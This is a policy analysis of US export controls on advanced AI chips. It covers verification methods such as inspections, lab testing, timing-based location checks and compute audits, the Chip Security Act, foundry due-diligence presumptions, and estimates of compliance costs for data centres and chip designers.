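If 1 per cent of the chips in a hall are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one missing chip, whether the hall should hold 5,000 chips or 100,000. At two minutes per chip, the check takes ten hours. The inspector needs a trustworthy list to draw the sample from, and the half-yearly inventory is useful mainly because it provides one. BIS generally has no such list for buyers without VEU status. Their licence applications and export filings show what suppliers shipped over the years, but not what is in the building now.

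The method also assumes that the servers on the racks are real. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the conspirators prepared for an inspection by setting out non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. An inspector who only compared the stickers with the inventory would have missed the replicas, but would have detected them by switching on a few machines.

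### Laboratory tests for chips going to China

The clearest example of outside testing in the current rules comes from ordinary licensing. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has considered some chip sales to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must pass through the United States to qualify. BIS still presumes that it will refuse reexports from third countries.

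The exporter chooses the laboratory and pays its fees. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, hold no stake in anyone involved in the sale, and not be controlled by a company from Macau or a D:5 country. It must test the chips on US customs territory. For each shipment, it can test a representative sample that it picks itself. It then certifies that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips are no higher than the exporter stated. The exporter sends the certificate to BIS before the goods leave. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason.

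Laboratory testing can therefore catch an exporter that ships a faster chip under the H200's name, but BIS relies on statements about who will be using the chip months later. The exporter has to obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's customer checks, describe the recipient's physical security, and list any intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran. If the recipient rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the recipient will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. BIS says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of this information, by whatever methods it thinks fit. However, it does not require an independent party to test the customer checks, although it does require one to test the chip's memory bandwidth.

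The limit on volume also depends on the exporter's records. BIS's explanation describes the limit in shipments, while the regulation uses total TPP, but the two measures give the same result for identical chips. If American customers have received a million units of a model, up to 500,000 can go to China and Macau. The American total runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the application, so a model near the end of its sales in the United States starts with a large allowance. BIS can compare the exporter's figures with export filings, but these cover only the shipments to China and Macau.

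Few H200 chips reached China at first. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, noted that BIS had by then approved more chips than had arrived. China also requires import licences. In August, James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was reportedly allowed up to 100,000 chips under US licences, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

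Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarised a New York Times investigation in November, which found that the Commerce Department had cleared H200s for Chinese firms with empty offices and ties to blacklisted companies. One was New Matrix, a Beijing firm that was to assemble servers. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). These are press accounts, partly from unnamed sources, and they don't show that any chips reached a military user. If the accounts are right, even perfect laboratory testing of the chips would not have stopped the licences from going to the wrong firms, but an officer who visited beforehand would have seen an empty office. BIS made 54 such visits worldwide in fiscal year 2025, and it processes about 30,500 licence applications a year.

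### Ten methods that could start within a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, September 2026) examines ways to check where chips are, who has them and what they do. Avellar and Grunewald considered only methods that could be put into practice in about a year with existing technology and legal powers, and they looked for ones that would not require a much larger BIS. The last column below gives their rating of how hard each method is to evade.

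| Method | Who could carry it out | What it could reveal | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | BIS, exporters, auditors | Goods, buyers or destinations that differ from the licence | Low |
| On-site inspection | BIS, auditors | Missing or dummy servers | High |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS, auditors | Servers leaving a watched room | Medium |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | BIS, auditors | Servers missing on the day | Medium |
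| Random requests to return a chip | BIS, auditors | Chips that have left the country | High |
| Timing signals from chips | Chip makers, with exporters or users | Running chips that are not where they should be | High |
| Stricter customer checks | Exporters, auditors, screening services | Hidden owners, before a sale | Medium |
| Audits of customer checks | Auditors, BIS | Exporters that skipped their checks | Medium |
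| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditors, with exporters or cloud companies | A use that makes no sense for the customer | Low |
| Audits of rented computing power | Cloud companies, BIS, auditors | Customers receiving more than a limit allows | Medium |

The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, not experimental results. They also depend on how much someone is trying to hide, as the random returns show. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace failed chips. One American computing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its 1,056 chips a year. At that rate, a fleet of 2,000 would need nine replacements a year. If BIS asked the owner of such a fleet for ten chips a year, the number of swaps would roughly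 double. The requests would almost certainly expose an owner that had sold half its chips, but the chance of exposing one that had sold 1 per cent would be about one in ten. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a forged chip.

The ping time that BIS suggested to National VEU applicants rests on a firmer physical limit. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the reply has to come back, so:

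greatest possible distance in kilometres = 100 × reply time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a trusted server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. The chip signs its answer with a built-in secret key, so another chip can't answer in its place. A slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is near or far, because networks are often slow and an owner can add delay on purpose. Someone with an unusually fast private line can deceive a system that estimates distance from typical network speeds, so a careful designer would use the maximum possible signal speed instead and place servers close to the chips.

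This method is cheap for what it offers. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that, for the whole industry, developing the chips' firmware would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and NVIDIA has confirmed that it is developing its own. But the method doesn't address remote use, and it misses diversion on the way to the data centre because a chip can't respond while it is packed in a crate.

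Checking remote use means looking at what the operator supplies. In an audit of rented computing power, the operator works out each customer's total from its billing and allocation records:

operations = peak operations per second × average utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

At 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, 700 H100s running for 30 days perform about 7 × 10²³ operations. The paper describes this as a method for future use, because the United States did not yet regulate cloud access when Avellar and Grunewald wrote it. The November rule has made the method more useful, but the rule's threshold applies to capacity, so the number of chips allocated to D:5 customers at one time would matter more to an auditor than the yearly total. The same allocation records contain both figures.

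Ansari rates billing records as usable now, although they cover only one provider at a time. Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model. It was right 95 per cent of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Counters inside the chip would give better evidence, but they would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to become common.

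Most of the ten methods could use outside auditors, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has some reason to pick a lenient one, as has happened in financial auditing. BIS could limit this problem by disqualifying auditors, as it can already disqualify testing laboratories, but assigning the auditors itself would probably work better.

### Location checks in Congress

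The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip. The requirement would apply to every covered chip, and the quoted passage makes no exception for buyers with trusted status.

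Commerce would have a wide choice of mechanisms. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. These differ greatly in what they can detect. An attestation would add another signed statement to those BIS already collects, while timing signals could expose a false statement.

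Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so a company could remove incriminating objects beforehand. The objection holds even though chip smuggling usually leaves an empty rack rather than an object to remove, because a company that knows the inspection date has time to fill the rack with replicas.

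There is less doubt that chips can report their location than the industry has suggested. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to questions, but his account fits with the company's own work on the technology.

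The Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators from both chambers had agreed. It includes the act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Bloomberg, as relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). On 9 December both chambers still had to vote (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026), and Bloomberg expected them to pass the new controls within days. If the final text keeps the committee's deadline, Commerce will have until about the end of 2027 to choose a mechanism and require it.

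## Trusted status for chip designers and packaging firms

An export control on AI chips works only if someone recognises them as AI chips. That is easy with NVIDIA's products, because the company advertises their performance. It is harder when a little-known company sends a design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry sees a layout with billions of transistors and relies on the customer's description of what the finished chip will do. If the customer lies, the foundry may ship an AI chip without a licence and never find out.

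The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with the Due Diligence Rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. BIS wrote that the risk of designers misstating their chips' capabilities was "not hypothetical", and that it had seen persistent efforts to get round the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Its earlier guidance had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that most large AI chips use. BIS had since found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a bare chip, or "die", with just under 50 billion transistors and pay another company to build it into a more powerful package. Foundries could not easily check, because contracts might forbid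 them to analyse a customer's design file and performance is hard to judge from the file.

BIS relies on the production process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can establish for themselves. It accepts a designer's own statement about performance only if the designer has a form of trusted status.

### The presumption and how to overcome it

Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to presume that any advanced logic chip they ship is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a, the part of the export code that covers the most powerful processors. "Advanced" means made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process, or with transistors that stand up from the chip's surface. This includes the main processors of modern phones and many chips for cars and network equipment. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging firms, so a distributor that later sells the chip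 can classify it by what it actually does.

A chip below the main threshold of 4,800 TPP can still fall under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The entry does not cover chips below 4,800 TPP that were not designed or marketed for data centres, so BIS also made manufacturers presume a data-centre purpose.

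A manufacturer can overcome the presumption with a data sheet or similar statement from an "approved" designer. BIS and other agencies chose the first 33 designers themselves, including NVIDIA, Apple, Boeing, MediaTek and Sony. Nearly all are large. Among other factors, the agencies considered whether a company had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up cannot have.

The foundry can also accept such a statement from an "authorised" designer, a provisional status for companies with headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which include Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. Neither the company nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the company must agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

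If BIS trusts neither the designer's word nor its address, the manufacturer can count transistors. The foundry can attest to the count if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries. Otherwise the attestation must come from one of 24 approved packaging firms, which mount dies in their final casing. The calculation is simple:

approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × area of the die

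The estimate uses the highest transistor density the production process allows, so it may be well above the true count. In close cases, the manufacturer can estimate the count from the design file instead. The count includes all the advanced dies in a package, so a package with two dies of 20 billion transistors each counts as 40 billion.

The total transistor count has to be below 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. BIS left out 2028. It presumably meant the 35 billion limit to cover both years, but under the literal wording the limit returns to 30 billion in 2028. Another paragraph of the published text reverses the comparison, so that as written, manufacturers must presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled.

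### A radar chip from Lyon

Imagine a 25-person company in Lyon that has designed a chip to process radar signals in cars. A foundry in Taiwan will make it and send the dies to Malaysia for packaging. The chip performs 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 160, about a thirtieth of the main threshold. The foundry must still presume that it is a data-centre chip, and since November 2026 such chips have needed a licence for Malaysia. (If the foundry packaged the chips in Taiwan and sent them straight to France, the presumption would matter much less, because neither destination now requires a licence.)

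The company isn't on the approved list, but it can be an authorised designer because its headquarters are in France. It gives the foundry its contact details and a data sheet showing the TPP and a performance density of about 2.7. The foundry then fills in a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions, where every "yes" is a warning sign that it must resolve. Several questions would be part of any customer check, such as those about matches with US lists and parent companies in D:5 countries. Others could produce a "yes" for an honest start-up. One is whether the website's internet address is in a different region from the office, which is true of any French company that rents a web server in Virginia. Another is whether the order is too large for the company's size, and a small firm with one big car-maker as its customer may have to explain that.

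Every three months, the foundry reports to BIS on its authorised designers, and it must file within 30 days of the end of each period. The report includes the form, the names and model numbers of the chips, and the quantities sold. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while there are many more designers.

Chip designers' authorised status was due to become harder to keep from 13 April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. S&P Global reported that BIS needed more time to process applications. It quoted Kevin Wolf, a former BIS official, as saying that designers in allied countries could carry on without worrying about a 180-day limit.

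The same worry arises again in January 2027, when a designer will be authorised only if it has applied for approved status, and only until 180 days after it applied. Read literally, this rewards companies for applying late. A company that applied on 1 September 2026 would lose its authorised status on 28 February, while one that applied on 31 December would keep it until 29 June. A company that applied in June 2026 would get no cover at all, even if BIS had caused the delay. BIS can hardly have intended that, and it could fix the problem by letting the authorised status last until it decides on the application.

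The application requires much less than the one for a data centre. The Lyon company describes its ownership, including any links with governments or armed forces, and lists the advanced chips it expects to design, with their performance and likely uses. It explains how it keeps records, promises to follow the rules and agrees to visits from US officials. It doesn't need a security plan or a customer list. The End-User Review Committee then considers the application under the same procedure as a VEU application. An approved company must ask BIS to modify its listing if control of the company changes.

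BIS expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 38 hours of paperwork, as PolicyRisk's *More Time for Techies* noted. That is about half an hour per request, which may be enough to fill in and send the email but not to classify every planned chip.

The Lyon company may not be the kind of applicant BIS had in mind. BIS's explanation refers to designers with plans to produce 3A090.a chips, but the regulation requires only experience of chip work or credible plans to do some.

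For this chip, the company may do better to rely on the transistor count than on trusted status. At an assumed 100 million transistors per square millimetre, a 60-square-millimetre die has about 6 billion, a fifth of the limit. If an approved firm packages the chip, the company needs no application and faces no 180-day deadline. A designer of a large network switch with, say, 45 billion transistors can't use this route, even if the switch can do little AI work, and so depends on trusted status.

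Trusted status is also more valuable to companies that design actual AI chips. Under the January 2025 rule, the licence exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips covers 3A090.a chips only if their designer is approved or authorised.

### Where the industry found the rule unworkable

The most awkward objection that the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) sent BIS in March 2025 is that a packaging firm may have to attest to a finished chip before it has received and packaged the dies. If the designer has no status, the foundry needs this attestation before it can ship the dies to the packaging firm, so in practice the firm can only attest to the planned design. This weakens the rule, because BIS wanted someone to confirm what was actually in the package. A provisional statement before shipping and a final count after packaging would solve the problem.

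The association also asked BIS to exempt "multi-project wafers", which let several customers split the cost of one production run and each get a few hundred dies to test. A company like the one in Lyon would probably make its first prototypes this way. The association called the paperwork for each submission a substantial burden, and suggested that BIS could cap the exemption at 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer in each run if it wanted some control. A few hundred small dies are no use for training a large model, so this looks like a safe concession. The association wanted a similar exemption for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own processes.

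The association's broadest request was to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which would have spared the radar chip the whole procedure. On its own, that exemption would be easy to abuse, since a customer could order dies with 9 billion transistors each and join several in one package. The association partly anticipated this and suggested that BIS could, if worried, limit the exemption to chips without high-bandwidth memory or anything equivalent, such as direct connections between dies. The proposal seems reasonable with that limit.

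The rule doesn't specify whether the transistor count includes "dummy" transistors, which designers add to empty areas of a chip only to help the factory process the surface evenly. It also doesn't specify whether an approved packaging firm's subsidiaries are approved too, which the Lyon company would need to know if its packaging plant in Malaysia belonged to such a subsidiary. BIS could simply answer yes for plants in most countries. The association also wanted a parent's attestation to suffice for packaging plants in D:5 countries. That is harder to accept, because BIS won't take even a foundry's own count if the foundry packages the chips there.

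### What the November 2026 rule took away

In its November 2026 rule, BIS narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. According to the most detailed account, a Korean trade press article by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, transistor counts no longer help overcome it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in one of the five countries, including Malaysia, that BIS added to the licence requirement.

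| Who vouches for the chip | What they attest to | Which designers can still use this |
|---|---|---|
| Approved designer | Performance | Any on BIS's list, which is closed to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, or with an ultimate parent there |
| Authorised designer | Performance | Those with headquarters in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country, and no location or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau |
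| Foundry that packages the chip | Transistor count | Those with no location or ultimate parent in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or the five added countries |
| Approved packaging firm | Transistor count | The same as for the foundry |

If the radar company were in Penang instead of Lyon, it could no longer rely on its chip's count of 6 billion transistors. It couldn't be an authorised designer either, because Malaysia is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5. Its manufacturers would need licences to send it its own chips unless it became an approved designer, and it would have no provisional status while it waited for approval. A Chinese designer can't apply for approval, so its manufacturers would need a licence even for a simple camera chip.

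Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count routes, as 이 reported. Their manufacturers could also lose orders because of the change. Six of the 24 approved packaging firms are Korean, including Samsung. The list also had 24 firms in January 2025, so BIS has probably added none since.

The change could affect some Malaysian companies. Oppstar, founded in Penang in 2014, started out designing chips at 16 nanometres (Chou, 2026, *Oppstar grows ASIC design ties with Japan, South Korea clientele*). Other Malaysian designers have joined a programme run by the Japanese foundry Rapidus for its 2-nanometre process (Tan, 2026, *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*). Every logic chip made on that process falls under the presumption. For a company like Oppstar, which designs chips for clients, the effect depends largely on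 whom BIS regards as the designer. The January 2025 rule defined five new terms, but not "designer". If a Japanese client counts as the designer, little changes, but if Oppstar does, the client's chip loses the transistor-count routes.

BIS explained briefly that it wants oversight of companies in certain countries that seek to use advanced production elsewhere. Shu (2026), in *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label*, described a growing number of Chinese technology firms that set up a company in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia to play down their origins. 이 reads the rule as a response to a more deliberate version of this practice, in which a front company splits an AI design into chips that are each below the transistor limit and has them made in Korea or Taiwan.

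BIS can't tell from a transistor count who will end up with a chip, but a designer's location is a crude substitute for knowing its owner. A Chinese group with a front company in Lyon keeps every route that a similar one in Singapore has lost, provided that it hides its ownership from the foundry, while an honest company in Penang loses those routes even for a chip that could never train a model. BIS could have kept the transistor count for designers in the five added countries at a much lower limit, such as the 10 billion that the industry association proposed, for chips with no direct connections to other dies. Designers of larger chips would still have had to go through vetting.

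## What compliance costs at different sizes

BIS estimated that a chip designer's request would take about half an hour, and its estimate for data centres was almost the same. In October 2024 it expected ten applications for Data Center VEU status and estimated that each would take the applicant 29.4 minutes, or less than five hours for all ten.

### What BIS counts

The estimate exists because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires US agencies to work out how much time people spend supplying information to the government. In the Federal Register notice, BIS used an existing average for the system through which companies apply for export licences and ask how to classify their goods, rather than making a new estimate for data centres. A VEU application is a different and much longer filing.

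Under the Act, the burden of a filing includes the time it takes to gather and prepare the information. BIS should therefore have counted the hours needed to prepare a security plan, a technology control plan and a description of the network. It should also have counted the two reports each holder owes every year, for which it allowed no time. BIS had no duty to count guards and walls here, because they fall outside the Act's definition of burden.

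Other agencies have made more realistic estimates for similar documents. DoD, GSA, and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2023) is a proposed rule on the security of computer systems that contractors run for the government. The agencies allowed eight hours for a company to read the rule and look through the documents it cites, and another 160 hours to write a single document, the strategy for continuous monitoring. Those 160 hours are more than 300 times what BIS allowed for an entire VEU application.

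BIS also published no analysis of how the October 2024 rule would affect small organisations. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires such an analysis only when an agency must first publish a proposal and invite comments. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from that step, so BIS did not have to publish one. BIS gave the same explanation when it removed three chipmakers from the VEU list in 2025 and when it changed its policy on sales to China in January 2026.

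An analysis under the Regulatory Flexibility Act might not have helped the companies with most at stake. The Act generally uses the Small Business Administration's definition of a small business, which requires a place of business in the United States, so a start-up in Qatar with one server hall would not count.

The January 2026 estimate also contains an arithmetic error. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected 100 more licence applications a year at 29.7 minutes each, which comes to 49.5 hours, but it put the total at 28.3 hours. BIS also expected a "minimal" increase in the work of reporting laboratory results, but it did not estimate what the laboratory would charge or what the Chinese recipient would spend on customer checks.

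In comments on the October 2022 controls, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2024) urged the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to consider complexity, uncertainty and burden when it designs rules. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, delayed compliance for 120 days, partly to give companies time to familiarise themselves with the text. The rule is about 48,600 words long and takes about four hours to read once at 200 words a minute.

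Companies can still give BIS better cost figures. An operator that has just traced the owners of 50 customers probably knows more than BIS about the cost of "robust due diligence". A company commenting on the November 2026 rule can file its costs confidentially, but it must explain the legal basis for confidentiality, start the file's name with "BC" and supply a public version.

### Spreading a fixed cost

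Most of what a trusted data centre has to do costs about the same whether it holds a thousand chips or several thousand. The yearly cost for each chip is roughly:

cost per chip = *F*/*n* + *v*

Compliance has a fixed annual cost and a cost that grows with each chip. If the fixed cost were $3 million a year, a round number chosen only for illustration, it would come to $3,000 per chip for an operator with 1,000 chips and $30 per chip for one with 100,000.

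A $30,000 chip that stays useful for five years loses $6,000 in value a year. Compliance at $3,000 a chip would add 50 per cent to that annual cost. At $30 a chip it would add 0.5 per cent, which a large company could easily absorb.

The cost that grows with each chip, *v*, is probably small. Two inventories a year, at two minutes a chip, take four minutes of staff time per chip. DoD, GSA and NASA used a rate of $91.10 an hour for computer staff, including benefits and overheads, so the counting costs about $6 per chip. Secure delivery, record-keeping and disposal might bring *v* to $20. Every operator pays roughly that much per chip, so *v* adds little to the difference in per-chip costs between large and small operators.

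The formula exaggerates the advantage of size because some costs recur at every site. A company with 100,000 chips may keep them in ten buildings, each with its own doors, guards and assessor's visit. If $1 million of the $3 million covers head-office work and the other $2 million recurs at each site, ten sites cost $21 million, or $210 a chip. A company with 1,000 chips in one building still pays $3,000 a chip, which is about 14 times as much, rather than the 100 times that the formula gives.

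The cost of customer checks depends more on the number of customers than on the number of chips. An operator that rents 2,000 chips to one pharmaceutical company has to trace the ownership of only that company. If it rents them to 200 start-ups instead and each check takes six hours, the checks cost about $109,000, or $55 a chip. Small operators often rely on small customers, so this cost may burden them more than *F* alone would indicate.

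### A sourced range for the fixed cost

Little direct evidence can exist of what Data Center VEU status costs, because probably few or no data centres ever held it. BIS's estimates, given in minutes, forecast the time needed to fill in forms and do not measure the work of compliance. Any estimate of the fixed cost has to come from similar duties elsewhere, and the closest are those under FedRAMP.

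The best official figures are for FedRAMP's Moderate level, one step below the High level that BIS chose. DoD, GSA, and NASA estimated that a contractor would spend $273,000 to $854,000 in the first year and $158,000 to $598,000 in each later year. Government experts produced these figures without surveying companies. They estimated the cost of applying the NIST catalogue to an existing system outside the cloud, then added 25 per cent for about 16 extra controls and a few other requirements.

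Averaged over five years, that is between $181,000 and $649,000 a year. This range seems to leave out the independent assessment, which the agencies priced separately for systems outside the cloud at $132,000 a year, made up of $52,000 for a design review and $80,000 for testers to try to break in. A trusted data centre would also have needed a yearly attestation, so it is reasonable to add this amount, which raises the range for *F* to between $313,000 and $781,000.

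| Chips | *F* = $313,000 | *F* = $781,000 | *F* = $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $1,565 | $3,905 | $15,000 |
| 1,000 | $313 | $781 | $3,000 |
| 2,000 | $157 | $391 | $1,500 |
| 10,000 | $31 | $78 | $300 |
| 100,000 | $3 | $8 | $30 |

On these figures, the compliance cost per chip for an operator with 1,000 chips is 5 to 13 per cent of the value a $30,000 chip loses in a year, which the operator would notice but could probably bear. An operator with 200 chips has a serious problem even at the top of the sourced range.

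The range is almost certainly too low for the data centre that BIS described. FedRAMP's Moderate baseline had 323 controls, compared with 410 for High. The estimate also assumes a system that already meets some of the catalogue's requirements. Building one from scratch would add roughly $22,000 to $73,000 a year, based on the agencies' figures. Nearly all of the estimate is for staff time, which comes to 2,900 to 8,200 hours in the first year, the equivalent of two to five full-time employees. At the low end, that leaves about $9,000 for equipment.

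The sourced range also excludes guards and a night watch. Keeping one analyst on duty at all hours costs about $800,000 a year at the agencies' wage. Guarding one entrance around the clock costs $307,000 a year at an assumed $35 an hour. One full-time employee to manage the vetting, reports and records costs about $159,000 a year. Adding these costs to the top of the sourced range brings *F* to just over $2 million.

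An *F* of $3 million is therefore on the high side for a single small site, but an operator that also had to replace $5 million worth of Chinese equipment, and spread the cost over five years, would reach it. An operator that shared its landlord's guards and hired outside monitoring could stay well below $1 million.

Most of the FedRAMP cost recurs, so losing trusted status early would raise its yearly average only modestly. If the company lost its status after two years instead of five, the average yearly cost of the controls would rise by about 12 per cent at the top of the range and 19 per cent at the bottom. The average yearly cost of new walls and replacement network equipment would rise by more, because the company pays for them at the start.

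Some of this spending would pay for itself by preventing cyber incidents. The same proposed rule cites a 2020 study for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which estimated the average cost of one incident at $5,000 to $226,000 for businesses with fewer than 1,000 employees and $102,000 to $40 million for larger ones. A small operator that avoided one bad incident every few years would recover part of its compliance costs. But the benefit seems to rise with size much faster than the cost, so large companies again get more for their money.

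### How much more a larger company pays

The FedRAMP estimate also suggests how costs vary with size, although the agencies did not say so directly. They expected 56 contractors a year to need the cloud controls, three of them small businesses, at a total first-year cost of $46 million. That matches the cost if the three small businesses pay $273,000 each and the other 53 contractors pay $854,000 each. The total for later years, $32 million, fits the same assumption. So the agencies seem to have expected a larger company to pay between three and four times as much as a small one.

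The Defense Department published separate compliance cost estimates for contractors of different sizes in October 2024, in the rule that set up its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The programme requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive government information before they can win certain contracts. The department's analysts broke each duty into tasks and multiplied the assumed hours by hourly rates.

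| Duty | Small company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: yearly self-assessment | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2: outside assessment and yearly statements, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3: one-off engineering | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
| Level 3: engineering in each year | $490,000 | $4.1 million |

At Level 1, the small company pays more than the larger one because the department assumed that the small company would hire outside help for work that a larger company's own staff can do. At Level 2, the larger company pays only about 12 per cent more, which suggests that the price of an assessment depends little on the size of the client.

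The department's Level 2 estimate leaves out the cost of the security controls themselves because the department reasoned that contracts already required them. A contractor that had ignored the requirement for years would have to pay far more than $104,670.

Level 3 is a better comparison for AI data centres, because its extra requirements are meant to keep out skilled, state-backed attackers, and the department did price the engineering. Spread over five years, the engineering costs the small company about $1.03 million a year, close to the estimate built from FedRAMP plus guards and a night watch. It costs the larger company about $8.3 million a year. The comparison is still limited, because a defence contractor protects documents and designs on ordinary office networks and has no reason to count processors or ask who owns its customers' parent companies.

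If a company with 100,000 chips pays eight times as much as one with 1,000, its cost per chip is about one-twelfth as high. If it pays three times as much, its cost per chip is about one thirty-third as high. Neither set of size classes was designed for chips, so these figures are rough, but they support the same conclusion as the example of the ten buildings. The disadvantage of being small is probably much less than a hundredfold, though still large enough to determine whether a business makes money.

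Customs programmes show who joins a trusted-user scheme when membership is voluntary. Under the US government's Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, importers and carriers secure their supply chains in return for fewer inspections. In the early 2020s, US Customs and Border Protection counted about 11,400 members, whose goods made up more than half of American imports by value. Well over 200,000 American companies import goods, so fewer than 6 per cent of importers had joined, even if we count as importers the many members that are carriers, brokers or foreign manufacturers.

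That pattern is consistent with high fixed costs but does not prove them. A shop that imports two containers a year gains almost nothing from faster inspections, so it would have little reason to join even if the security were free. Chip buyers have more to gain from each approval, because a licence can take months and one order may be worth more than the shop's annual sales. The customs evidence is therefore more useful for predicting which firms will join than for estimating what joining costs them.

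### What individual licences cost

BIS charges no fee for a licence application, but the applicant pays staff and lawyers to describe the deal, collect the buyer's papers and answer officials' questions. Waiting for a decision also costs the applicant money, as would a refusal.

Estimates from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't account for everything companies save by holding VEU status. When three chipmakers lost that status, BIS expected 1,000 extra license applications a year. At 29.7 minutes each and $91.10 an hour, these would take 495 hours and cost about $45,000, or $15,000 per company. If that were the whole saving, few companies would have answered the government's questions and admitted its inspectors, yet some kept VEU status for well over a decade. Either the applications take far longer than half an hour or companies care mainly about delay and refusal, and probably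 both are true. BIS's figure thus understates the cost of both gaining and losing trusted status.

The estimate of 1,000 covers only the companies in the notice. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* adds that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had an unpublicised approval for its Nanjing factory, and any licences for that factory would add to that number. Suppliers also had to secure their licences within the four-month notice period, so a slow decision could have stopped deliveries to a working plant.

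Waiting times are hard to predict. An executive order from 1995 gives the government 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but time officials spend waiting for information does not count. BIS reported an average of 38 days and a refusal rate of about 2 per cent for fiscal year 2023. Those figures cover all controlled goods, many of them routine, so an application for thousands of AI chips is likely to take longer and receive closer scrutiny.

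Being refused a licence can cost a company more than all its other compliance costs combined. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025), BIS planned to approve licences that would let the former VEU holders keep their existing factories running, but not licences to expand capacity or upgrade technology. For a chipmaker that has to move to a new process every few years, the loss from being unable to upgrade far exceeds any saving on paperwork.

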